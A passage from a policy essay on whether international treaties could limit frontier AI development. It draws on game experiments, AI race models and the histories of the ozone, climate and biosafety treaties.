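The less precise warning did no good. The more precise one clearly raised contributions in the second half, but with only ten groups of each kind, the improvement in the chance of avoiding catastrophe was not statistically significant. After the more precise warning, the average group was about $2 per player short of the $132 that would have removed the danger, and only 20 per cent of groups reached that total.

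Hurlstone and colleagues point out that uncertainty did less harm in games with several rounds than in Barrett and Dannenberg's single-round games, where the chance of success fell almost to zero. This is mildly encouraging, since states deal with each other repeatedly and can respond to what others do.

A warning may also reveal that the threshold is closer than people thought. In Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, 750 people played online in groups of five, and each player had 40 tokens. Some groups began with a threshold of 50–150 tokens and learned halfway through that it was 135–165 or 145–155. They gave more, and nearly all reached 100 tokens, the midpoint of the original range. But only 28 per cent reached 150 after the less precise warning and 36 per cent after the more precise one. Among groups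 that faced a threshold of 100–200 from the start, 28 per cent reached 150.

Even when groups knew from the beginning that they needed exactly 150 tokens, three-quarters of everything they had, only 64 per cent succeeded. All succeeded when they needed 100. Knowing the threshold for danger may therefore not be enough if avoiding the danger requires a very large sacrifice.

### Where AI becomes dangerous

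These players were students and online volunteers risking small sums, and the experimenters gave them equal resources. Governments have far more at stake, can negotiate for years and can punish each other. The exact dividing line in the experiments therefore doesn't carry over to AI, but the reason for it applies to any agreement in which a small breach probably does no harm.

Threshold uncertainty is large for AI, because nobody knows how much training compute would produce a system that people can't control, or whether any amount would. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI becomes dangerous somewhere between a treaty's cap and 1,000 times the cap, and that the threshold is equally likely to fall in each of the three tenfold steps. A state that secretly trains a model with ten times the permitted compute then adds about 3.3 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. With the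 payoffs in the worked choice, its expected loss is about 37 and its gain about 60, so it should cheat. If researchers established that any danger must lie within the first tenfold step, cheating would add 10 points and the expected loss would be 110, which exceeds the gain, so the state should comply.

Deep uncertainty is one of the best reasons treaty supporters have for precaution, but each party can also use it as an excuse to think that its own next model will probably be fine. A state that judged every option by its least favourable probability would not reason this way, because it would assume that the danger lay just above the cap. But in the experiment with unknown odds, people gave less than they did when they knew the odds, so it would be unwise to rely on states being that cautious.

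A bad enough outcome can give a state reason to comply despite the uncertainty. If the state scores the catastrophe at −10,000 instead of −1,000, the same breach leaves it more than 330 points worse off, and it should comply. Whether states comply therefore depends heavily on how bad their leaders think the worst case would be for their own country.

AI may also differ from climate change because one reckless developer could cause the catastrophe alone. Cutting emissions does some good even if other countries cheat, but restraint in AI may do very little if one capable rival keeps going. This gives each state more reason to comply if it expects all the others to, and less if it expects even one to cheat.

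### Not knowing who will win

States can agree on a treaty more easily when they don't yet know whether they will gain or lose from it, because they can judge it by its average effect. Economists call this lack of knowledge a "veil of uncertainty", which resembles Rawls's thought experiment about justice.

Suppose that a race to build superintelligence leaves the winner with 100 and the loser with −60, after allowing for the chance of disaster, while a treaty gives each side 40. If two states are equally likely to win, racing is worth 20 to each, and both should sign. If one state comes to think it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth 68 to it, and it should refuse. Racing becomes the better choice for a state once it puts its chance of winning above 62.5 per cent.

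In 1998, Seong-lin Na and Hyun Song Shin modeled environmental treaties among three countries. They found that the countries could cooperate more widely, and did better on average, if they negotiated before learning which of them would benefit most from cutting pollution. Charles Kolstad and Alistair Ulph later studied countries that share the same uncertainty about how much damage pollution does. They found that resolving this uncertainty before countries decide on a treaty generally lowers the total benefit it can achieve.

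These results are a reason to negotiate over AI early, and they complicate the case for waiting. In three years, governments may know more about where the danger lies, which would help them cooperate, but they may also know more about who is ahead, which would not. They already have a fair idea of who is ahead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. An American president could see that as a winning lead, while a Chinese leader could see it as a gap that is about to close. One of them must be wrong, but neither will sign a treaty if both expect to win.

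### Racing when everyone can lose

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by neglecting safety. The model addresses how careful the teams would be, which the prisoners' dilemma doesn't explain. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. The team with the highest value of ability minus safety wins. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e measures how much they mind losing to a rival.

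Suppose two teams know each other's abilities and one leads by d. The variable e measures how bad each team considers losing the race, where 1 means as bad as a disaster. The leader can choose a safety level of up to d/e before the other team would rather take more risk and overtake it. If the lead is 0.2 and e is 1, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If e is 0.25, it can choose 0.8. If e is 0.2 or less, it can be completely safe.

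States may race recklessly to develop AI if they are too afraid of losing, even when they all know that a disaster would hurt the winner too. A treaty could reduce the danger without slowing anyone down if it made losing less frightening, for instance by guaranteeing the loser a share of the benefits.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the teams took more risks when they knew more about each other's abilities. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later found that such knowledge can either raise or lower the risk. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while rivals who learn that they are close may cut back on safety to get ahead. The second effect can be larger when a small lead is enough to win. Inspectors who reveal how close two countries are could therefore increase the risk if the treaty leaves those countries room to race.

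Whether states keep to a treaty depends heavily on whether their leaders believe that an AI race could harm even the winner. Some people in the industry seem to believe this. In July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a letter about being able to slow development. According to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, OpenAI responded that AI might at some point advance so fast that "the world will need to pace" it. The same month, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) notes that US Vice President JD Vance had read the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*.

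This is weak evidence about governments. OpenAI was talking about the future, and people can read a scenario without believing it. Even a leader who is convinced of the danger needs to think the rival leader is convinced too. If one leader sees the situation as in this section's second table and the other sees it as in the first, the one who sees the first table will race, and the other may as well race too. Statements in talks between the United States and China can't show whether a leader is convinced, because a government that wants to slow its rival has reason to sound frightened even if it isn't.

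### What one company's delay buys

In November 2026, Anthropic provided a rare indication of what restraint achieves when others don't have to join in. Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he had called in September for a slowdown in AI development. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees to work such as alignment.

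In December, the AI Futures Project modelled the global effect of Anthropic's six-week delay. Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by two to three days. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and for Anthropic it probably was.

The estimate is modeled rather than measured, and it leaves out the main purposes of the delay. Better security might stop someone from stealing the weights, and better alignment might make the eventual AI model safer, whatever other companies do. Anthropic's example could also encourage others to slow down. But a company that holds back alone sacrifices a lot for the amount of extra time it gives the world.

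The American government could make all the developers in the country stop at once, which would solve the prisoners' dilemma among American companies without a treaty. But if Chinese developers are 6 to 12 months behind and keep up their pace, even an indefinite American pause would postpone a given capability by only about 6 to 12 months, or perhaps somewhat longer if Chinese developers depend on copying American advances. Any longer delay would require China's cooperation. If fear of an uncertain threshold does not secure that cooperation, the parties will have to create other incentives to join and comply, such as restrictions on trade with countries that stay out.

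## Ozone and climate treaties compared

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay out of it, and every country has joined. The climate treaties have no such penalty, and greenhouse gas emissions have kept rising. In both cases, gases from one country do damage everywhere and stay in the air for a very long time, and scientists could not say how bad the damage would be when governments first had to decide. Two cases can't prove much about treaties in general, but they show what can happen when states commit early.

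### A treaty signed before the evidence was in

Manufacturers first used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerator coolants because the alternatives were toxic or flammable, and later used them mostly in spray cans. In 1974, the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone in a chain reaction. Ozone blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, and researchers had recently linked its loss to skin cancer.

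Nobody had yet measured any such loss, and an executive at DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, told a Senate panel that the hypothesis was "purely speculative". Americans still cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, as Sunstein recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), and in 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs as propellants except in essential uses. Spray cans were easy to do without. Most European governments settled for voluntary codes. Britain earned a lot of foreign exchange by exporting CFCs, and Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest producers, had great influence on the British government.

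In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It was a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and institutions and leaves specific limits to later agreements called protocols. The parties promised to cooperate and share research, but they did not have to cut production of any substance. The same year, American officials presented a worst case, a new theory that ozone levels could collapse suddenly, and argued for immediate action. European leaders called this "scare-mongering".

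Two months after the Vienna meeting, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 per cent between 1957 and 1984. The discovery of this "hole" transformed the negotiations, but it did not prove Rowland and Molina right, because scientists still disagreed about whether chlorine, unusual winds or solar activity had caused it. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while research aircraft were still taking the Antarctic measurements that would help settle the question. In March 1988, the Ozone Trends Panel, which NASA had set up, concluded that CFCs were the main cause and that ozone was declining globally. Sunstein lists these findings among those that led to the protocol, but they came six months after the signing. Banerjee (2025), in *Montreal Protocol*, adds that the evidence on how ultraviolet radiation affects people was also inconclusive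 at the time.

The first limits were a compromise between the United States, which had proposed a 95 per cent cut in CFCs, and the Europeans, who had proposed a freeze. They agreed to cut CFCs by 50 per cent by 1998 and to freeze the main halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. Models suggested that a 50 per cent cut would keep ozone loss very small, but the 1988 findings made it look inadequate. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000, and two years later they brought the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996. They have since extended the treaty to nearly 100 chemicals.

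The Montreal Protocol requires its parties to review its limits at least every four years, based on scientific, environmental, technical and economic assessments. Standing panels of experts made these reviews easier. Engineers from companies that used CFCs served on the technical panels, so governments could find out which uses already had a workable substitute.

### Why every country joined

DuPont changed its position in stages. In 1986, after making progress on substitutes, it supported an international freeze as a precaution while denying that CFCs were an imminent hazard. Early in March 1988, its chairman told American senators that the evidence did not call for drastic cuts. Later that month, after the Ozone Trends Panel reported, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

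Sunstein thinks public relations probably played a part, especially as CFCs were not very profitable. American producers probably also expected to profit from selling substitutes. The 1978 ban had already given them a reason to look for substitutes, and a company that has to switch products would prefer that its competitors have to switch too. DuPont argued that any agreement should be as broad as possible, because production would otherwise move to countries that had not signed. By 1990, ICI saw similar commercial opportunities, and the European Community was pressing for faster cuts.

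The trade restrictions dealt with the danger that DuPont had described. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later rules covered exports and products such as refrigerators. Suppose that staying out saves a country 5 units, but each party's refusal to trade with it costs it 0.1. If the treaty has 30 parties, the country loses only 3 units of trade by staying out, so it doesn't join. If there are 60 parties, it loses 6 and should join, which raises the cost of staying out for the countries that remain outside. The restrictions therefore needed a large group of countries from the start. The protocol could take effect only when at least 11 states, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

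The threat alone was not enough to persuade poorer countries. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for over 90 per cent of its CFCs. The protocol let developing countries increase their use up to a set level for ten years before they had to make cuts, and richer countries agreed to help pay for the change. Sunstein puts the initial sum at $400 million. Developing and developed countries are equally represented in running the resulting Multilateral Fund, and the parties approved another $695 million for it in Kigali in November 2026, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

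The ozone layer is recovering slowly. If countries keep to their current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to projections from the 2022 scientific assessment cited in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next full assessment may revise those dates. It is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

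The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of whether the treaty is working. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in recent decades (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, attributes its size to unusual weather. A NASA researcher estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had remained at their 2000 peak.

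The protocol has also had some faults. Its drafters exempted chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, on the assumption that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, show that this exemption has slowed the ozone layer's recovery. Many companies also replaced ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but strongly warm the climate. The precaution thus created a new danger, but the parties could use the existing treaty to reduce it, and in 2016 they added HFCs. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), nearly all parties have met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

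### Was this worst-case reasoning?

In 1985 the Americans made the clearest worst-case argument in this history, but it failed to persuade the Europeans. Two years later, the US government was divided. The EPA wanted strict controls, but the president's budget office was sceptical of them. According to a senior participant, a cost-benefit study by the Council of Economic Advisers was a major breakthrough in the dispute because it found that the benefits of preventing deaths from skin cancer far outweighed the costs.

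The table below gives the EPA's estimates from the time, as Sunstein reports them. Dollar figures are in billions of 1985 dollars and cover only the United States.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs | – | 21 | 21 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

The benefits of the Montreal Protocol were about 170 times its costs, and the United States stood to gain 65 times what it spent even if no other country acted. These ratios justified the treaty even if the science was very uncertain. It would have broken even on expected value with only a 0.6 per cent chance that CFCs were harmful, assuming no benefit if they were harmless. For the United States acting alone, the break-even probability was 1.5 per cent.

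These numbers deserve some suspicion because they include deaths up to 2165, most of the benefit depends on a low discount rate, and, as Sunstein notes, the EPA may have had an interest in making the treaty look good. But if the benefits arrive a century from now on average, discounting them by an extra 2 per cent a year shrinks them about sevenfold, and the break-even chance is still only about 4 per cent.

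Sunstein's later worldwide estimate, based on a 1997 Canadian study, favours the treaty much less strongly. It stops at 2060 and counts about 333,500 avoided deaths from skin cancer, whereas the EPA had projected about five million in the United States alone. It puts the benefits at roughly $1.1 trillion and the costs at $235 billion, which gives a break-even chance of 21 per cent. The treaty still looks well worth its cost to anyone who thought Rowland and Molina were probably right, but not to someone who thought their idea far-fetched.

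Another view is that the decision went further than the evidence supported. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the treaty imposed real short-term costs to guard against dangers that rested on theories rather than proven data. His description is accurate and compatible with the EPA's calculations. The negotiators did not know how much damage CFCs would do, or even what had caused the hole, but the limits were cheap enough for a moderately credible theory to justify them.

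The ozone negotiations were precautionary in the sense of Rio's Principle 15, because governments did not wait for scientific certainty. Supporters of strict limits also stressed irreversibility, since some CFCs last for a century or more and delay would make later measures more expensive. But nobody applied maximin. A government considering only the worst case would have had no reason to ask what the limits cost, or to accept a 50% cut instead of demanding a complete ban.

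The treaty mattered even though the United States would have gained by acting alone. Many countries did cut their CFCs before the protocol took effect, and by more than it required. Barrett's theory predicts something like this, because treaties that everyone joins often ask for little more than countries would have done anyway. Sunstein replies that some of those early cuts may have happened only because countries knew a treaty was coming. The last row of the table is better evidence that the treaty mattered. By 2100, American action alone would have prevented only one of the 50 percentage points of ozone loss, because other countries' emissions were growing. American restraint was worth its cost, but alone it would mostly have delayed the loss.

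According to the editors of the 2008 reprint of Sunstein's article, the lawyer Daniel Magraw replied that Sunstein underplays the differences between ozone depletion and climate change, and that cost-benefit analysis is not a reliable method. Magraw seems to assume that Sunstein's explanation of the treaty requires the analysis to be reliable, but it depends only on what officials believed about costs and benefits, whether or not they were right. A harder problem is that CFCs also had good substitutes and few producers, and two treaties are too few to show how much of the difference is due to each of these advantages.

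### The climate treaties

Climate negotiators also began with a framework convention and followed it with a protocol. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, adopted in 1992, has a precaution clause, Article 3.3, that is close to Rio's Principle 15. More than 180 countries signed the convention. It set no quantitative limits on emissions, largely because the United States resisted them, and a country could comply with Article 3.3 while its emissions grew.

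The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set a binding requirement for industrialised countries as a group to cut their emissions to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level, on average over 2008 to 2012. The targets were cuts of 7 per cent for the United States, 6 per cent for Japan and 8 per cent for the European Union. Developing countries had no targets, including China and India, where emissions were growing fast.

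Some of the targets asked for very little. Russia could emit as much as it had in 1990, although the collapse of its economy had already reduced its emissions to 70 per cent of that level. It could sell the unused allowance to other countries. Sunstein makes a similar point about Germany, whose emissions had fallen by 10 per cent since 1990 as East German industry closed down. (He measures this against the EU-wide target of 8 per cent. The EU later divided that target among its members and gave Germany a much larger cut of 21 per cent.)

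The United States had to do the most, and estimates of what that would cost varied widely. An early Clinton administration study put the rise in petrol prices at 4 to 6 cents a gallon, while an industry-funded study put it at 65 cents. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that the most likely total cost to the United States was $325 billion. They put the net cost to the whole world at only $217 billion, because Russia and eastern Europe would earn so much by selling permits. Prominent analyses found that the benefits to the United States would be much smaller than its costs.

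Months before the Kyoto meeting, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or leave developing countries without commitments. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never submitted it for ratification, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. The protocol took effect in 2005 without the United States.

Canada ratified Kyoto and promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level. Its emissions rose well above that level, and in December 2011 it gave notice of withdrawal. Its environment minister said that staying would have meant spending about C$14 billion on other countries' allowances. The withdrawal took effect a year later, just before the end of the period for meeting the target, and Canada faced no penalty. Kyoto had no trade restrictions. Its compliance rules required a country that missed its target to make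 up the shortfall, plus 30 per cent, in the next period, but a country could avoid this by not accepting another target.

Researchers disagree about how much Kyoto reduced emissions. Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen (2016) found that all 36 countries that fully participated complied with their targets, and that only nine had to buy allowances to do so. But compliance is weak evidence that Kyoto reduced emissions, since Russia could comply without doing anything. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012) estimated that countries with targets emitted about 7 per cent less than they otherwise would have, but that their carbon footprints, which include emissions from making imported goods, did not change. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) compared the major emitters with combinations of similar countries that had no targets and found very little evidence that Kyoto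 had reduced their emissions. At best, Kyoto led to modest cuts at home that imports may well have cancelled out.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 instead lets each country set its own target. Countries must report on their progress but have no legal duty to reach their targets. This attracted nearly every country, including China and India. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft decision from the UN climate conference in November 2026, counts 167 parties with new national plans. It puts expected warming at around 2.6°C if countries carry out their plans in full, compared with more than 4°C in some projections from before the agreement. That comparison probably overstates the treaty's effect, because renewable energy also became much cheaper in those years and the draft uses the more alarming projections as its starting point. Fossil carbon dioxide emissions were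 about 75 per cent higher in 2024 than in 1990.

The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026, a year after giving notice. The treaty contains no penalty for leaving, so the decision did little harm to the country beyond damaging its reputation.

### Where AI fits

The table compares the two earlier problems with frontier AI on the features that seem to have mattered most.

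| | Ozone | Climate | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Other chemicals did the same jobs | Good for electricity, weaker for some industries | Narrow or smaller systems for some uses |
| Producers | A few chemical companies | Almost every business and household | A few developers and even fewer chip makers |
| Cost of limits | Low, and lower than expected | High and disputed | Unknown, possibly enormous |
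| Measurement | Production records and air samples | Fuel records and air samples | Large computing sites, but not danger itself |
| Who gains without limits | Producers with no substitute ready | Fossil fuel exporters and heavy industry | Leading developers and the states that host them |
| Penalty for staying out | Restrictions on trade | None | Loss of access to chips, if suppliers agree |

AI looks most like ozone in its small number of producers. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, nearly all of them in the United States or China. Chip supply is even more concentrated. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. CFCs were much easier to make than these chips, and many countries learned how. This concentration would give an AI treaty an advantage that the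 ozone treaty lacked, although the advantage would weaken as China develops its own chip industry and developers find ways to train capable models with less computation.

Concentrated supply could also allow a trade penalty like the Montreal Protocol's, with the parties refusing to sell advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to any country that stayed out. This might well persuade most countries, since they can't make such chips themselves, but it is less likely to persuade the United States or China. The ozone restrictions brought in countries one by one after most of the large consumers had already joined, whereas an AI treaty would achieve little if either of these two stayed out. The United States has also restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, so China already faces part of the penalty for staying out. Lifting those restrictions might be a better incentive for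 China to join than threatening to extend them.

AI training is harder to measure than CFC use was. Governments could calculate a country's use of CFCs by adding its production and imports and subtracting its exports, and they could check the result against measurements of the atmosphere. In 2018, scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Within a year they had traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. AI training leaves no trace in the atmosphere, so a treaty would have to rely on finding and inspecting the computers.

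AI differs from ozone more sharply in the cost of limits. In the worked choice, the treaty breaks even when the chance of danger is about 5.5 per cent, which lies between the EPA's 0.6 per cent for ozone and the 21 per cent from the later global estimate. But those payoffs were illustrative, and raising the value of benign AI from 100 to 10,000 moved the break-even chance to 91 per cent. No plausible assumption about spray cans and refrigerators could have changed the ozone figures that much. Industry overstated the cost of replacing CFCs, which is a reason to discount the highest estimates of what limits on AI would cost. But companies could replace CFCs because customers wanted cold food, and any chemical that kept it cold would do. If what people want from AI is the capability itself, a less capable model isn't a substitute.

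Some substitutes may still appear. A company that found a reliable way to control very capable systems would, like DuPont, have an interest in making its competitors meet the same standard. The 1978 aerosol ban suggests that domestic rules can encourage companies to find substitutes, because it gave American companies a reason to develop alternatives years before the treaty. Similarly, if a country required its own developers to prove their models safe, those developers might want the rule to apply abroad. So far, nobody has a reliable way to control systems far more capable than people, and DuPont became fully committed only when it had a substitute to sell.

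Rivalry makes AI harder to govern by treaty than climate change. No government feared that a rival would gain military dominance by continuing to use CFCs. Energy matters to national power, but a country does not expect to gain a permanent advantage over its neighbour by burning more coal, whereas some leaders do expect such an advantage from AI. The United States gained from cutting CFCs even when other countries did not cut theirs, but a government that limits AI alone may end up worse off than if nobody had limited it. Promises of money would not easily make up for this, although the Multilateral Fund is a good precedent for sharing the benefits of AI with countries that will never build frontier models.

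Governments may also be unwilling to discuss who expects to win. In *The Worst of Times* (2008), Magraw recalls helping to organise a 1990 conference on the winners and losers from climate change, and says that parts of the American government disliked the subject. Yet national interest explains much of what happened. Britain urged the world to "wait and learn" about ozone when it had CFCs to export, and later became one of the strongest supporters of limits on greenhouse gases. The United States moved in the opposite direction. Neither country was consistently more cautious than the other, so a government's record on environmental precaution is a poor guide to what it would accept on AI.

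It also helped the ozone treaty that damage built up gradually. Every tonne of CFCs kept out of the atmosphere did some good, so the first limit, a 50 per cent cut, was useful even though it was too weak, and the parties had time to correct it. The Antarctic hole was a visible warning, and it appeared over a continent where almost nobody lives. If AI has a threshold beyond which people lose control of it, a cap set slightly too high might do no good, and the first unmistakable sign of danger could come too late.

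Even with that warning, twenty-eight months passed between the report of the hole and the signing of the Montreal Protocol, and another fifteen before it took effect. That was quick for a treaty, partly because the Vienna Convention already existed and diplomats had been arguing about CFCs for years. AI developers release several generations of models in that much time, which strengthens the case for negotiating most of an AI treaty in advance.

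## The biosafety protocol and precaution as a legal rule

The precaution clauses in the ozone and climate treaties are general statements, and no official has to apply them to a particular product. In the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty about trade in genetically modified organisms, negotiators put precaution into the articles under which a country decides whether to admit a particular seed or animal. Governments adopted the protocol in January 2000 and it took effect in September 2003, so countries now have more than twenty years' experience with a binding precautionary rule for a new technology.

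### How the protocol works

The protocol covers "living modified organisms", meaning living things with a new combination of genetic material produced by modern biotechnology. Its main tool is called advance informed agreement. Suppose a company wants to ship a modified maize seed to a country for planting there for the first time. Under the text in the Centre for International Law's *2000 Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000), four things have to happen:

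1. The exporting country, or the company, notifies the importing country in writing and describes the organism.
2. The importing country acknowledges the notice within 90 days.
3. The importing country assesses the risks, or makes the exporter do so, and can charge the company for the cost.
4. Within 270 days of the notice, the importing country approves the seed, prohibits it, asks for more information or extends the deadline. Unless it consents unconditionally, it must give reasons.

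If the importing country never answers, its silence does not count as consent.

Under Article 10.6, a lack of scientific certainty about how much harm an organism might do "shall not prevent" a country from taking a decision to avoid or minimise that harm. Article 11.8 sets almost the same rule for crops imported for food, animal feed or processing.

These articles differ from Rio's Principle 15, which says states should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone action. Article 10.6 instead lets a country restrict imports despite that uncertainty. It is also easier to trigger, because the possible harm does not have to be serious or irreversible and the response does not have to be cost-effective. But it does not require restrictions, so a country that assesses every modified seed and then admits all of them complies fully.

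The strict procedure also does not apply to most modified crops in trade, because they cross borders as grain to be eaten or processed. A country that approves such a crop at home only has to inform the others through an online clearing house within 15 days, and each importing country then decides under its own laws. Organisms that stay inside a laboratory are exempt from advance agreement, and the protocol does not cover human medicines covered by other agreements.

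The protocol does not ban development. Parties must ensure that people develop and handle modified organisms in ways that prevent or reduce risks, but they choose how, and each country's veto covers only its own territory. This arrangement suits products that do harm mostly in the countries that admit them. It would suit some AI harms, such as dangerous medical advice from a foreign chatbot. It would do very little about loss of control, because a country could refuse to admit a model and still suffer a catastrophe that the model started abroad.

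### Who stayed out

The *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety Ratification List* (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2026) showed 173 parties in July 2026, including China, India, Brazil and the European Union. Several of the largest exporters of genetically modified crops have not joined. According to the Biosafety Clearing-House's *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol*, Argentina, Canada and Chile signed but never ratified, and the United States, Australia and Russia did not sign. The United States could not have joined without ratifying the protocol's parent treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity, which it has never done.

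These countries lost little by staying out. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-parties, but the Cartagena Protocol only requires that such trade be "consistent with the objective" of the treaty. An American company can therefore sell modified grain to a party as long as it follows that party's import rules. Joining did not have to be much of a burden either, since Brazil acceded in 2003 and still became the second-largest grower of modified crops, after the United States.

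An AI treaty on this model would probably be popular, because most countries import AI and would like a legal right to refuse it. But if the main exporters stayed out again, the treaty would not bind the countries whose restraint matters most.

### What the evidence says about modified crops

Scientists have looked hard for harm from the crops. In 2010, the European Commission summarised more than 130 research projects by over 500 independent groups and concluded that genetically modified organisms are not in themselves riskier than products of conventional breeding. In 2016, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed about 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops on sale were riskier to eat than other crops. It also compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten these crops since the 1990s,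 with those in western Europe, where people ate far less of them, and found no difference that the crops could explain.

The same committee found no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems, but it called the evolution of resistant weeds and insects a serious problem for farmers. A 2014 analysis of 147 studies by the economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim found that adopting modified crops had, on average, cut chemical pesticide use by 37 per cent and raised farmers' profits by 68 per cent.

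In 2015, Angelika Hilbeck and colleagues published a statement, with about 300 signatories, denying that there is a scientific consensus on safety. They were right that each modification is different, so a good record for existing crops cannot prove that the next one is safe. But the reviews are strong evidence against the fear that moving genes between species is dangerous in itself.

### What the delay cost

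Golden Rice is the usual example of precaution doing harm. Its inventors added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills many children in poor countries. The inventors announced the rice in 2000, and no country let farmers grow it commercially until the Philippines did in 2021.

In 2014, the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman used an option-value model to estimate that, for India's delay to be justified, the government would have had to perceive drawbacks to Golden Rice of at least $199 million a year for about a decade. They interpreted this figure as a measure of the opposition's political power, and estimated that the delay had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of healthy life.

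The estimate depends on when the rice could have been ready and how well it would have worked. The first version contained too little beta-carotene to do much good, and a version with up to 23 times as much appeared only in 2005. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that breeders were still struggling to make Golden Rice yield as well as ordinary varieties, and that activists were not to blame for most of the delay. The benefits were also uncertain. In 2006, Alexander Stein, H. P. S. Sachdev and Qaim estimated that Golden Rice could reduce the burden of vitamin A deficiency in India by 9 to 59 per cent.

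In *Golden Rice* (2019), the science writer Ed Regis takes nearly the opposite view from Stone and Glover. He thinks regulation caused much of the technical delay because strict rules on field trials slowed the breeding, and he blames the Cartagena Protocol's precautionary approach in particular. The two causes are hard to separate. If technical problems unrelated to regulation explain seven of the ten years, and the losses were spread evenly, India lost about 420,000 years of healthy life because of precaution, instead of 1.4 million. That would still be a very large loss to accept to avoid a danger that the reviews did not find.

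In April 2024, a Philippine appeals court revoked the permit for growing Golden Rice until its developers could show that it was safe. The judges relied on disagreement among scientists and on the precautionary principle, which is part of the Philippines' own rules for environmental cases.

### Domestic law or the treaty?

Defenders of the protocol reply that the strictest rules came from national law, and the dates mostly support them. European governments stopped approving new modified crops in the late 1990s, before the protocol existed. Zambia refused American maize during a food shortage in 2002, two years before it acceded. Hungary has put its opposition to modified crops in its constitution. *Target 17*, a comparison of national biodiversity plans, finds that positions on growing the crops range from constitutional prohibition to permits based on scientific review. The protocol is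 compatible with both Hungary's policy and Brazil's, so it can't explain much of the difference between them.

The protocol still had an effect. Many poorer countries had no biosafety laws in 2000, and a United Nations programme helped more than a hundred of them draft some so that they could carry out the protocol. Governments that were already nervous also found it easier to refuse a crop once a treaty allowed them to do so without waiting for proof of harm. The protocol seems to have spread precaution and made it respectable, while national politics determined how strict each country's rules would be.

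The protocol also does little to end a restriction whose original reasons no longer hold. An exporter with new evidence can ask for a review, and the importing country must reply within 90 days and give reasons, but it does not have to change its decision.

### The ruin argument

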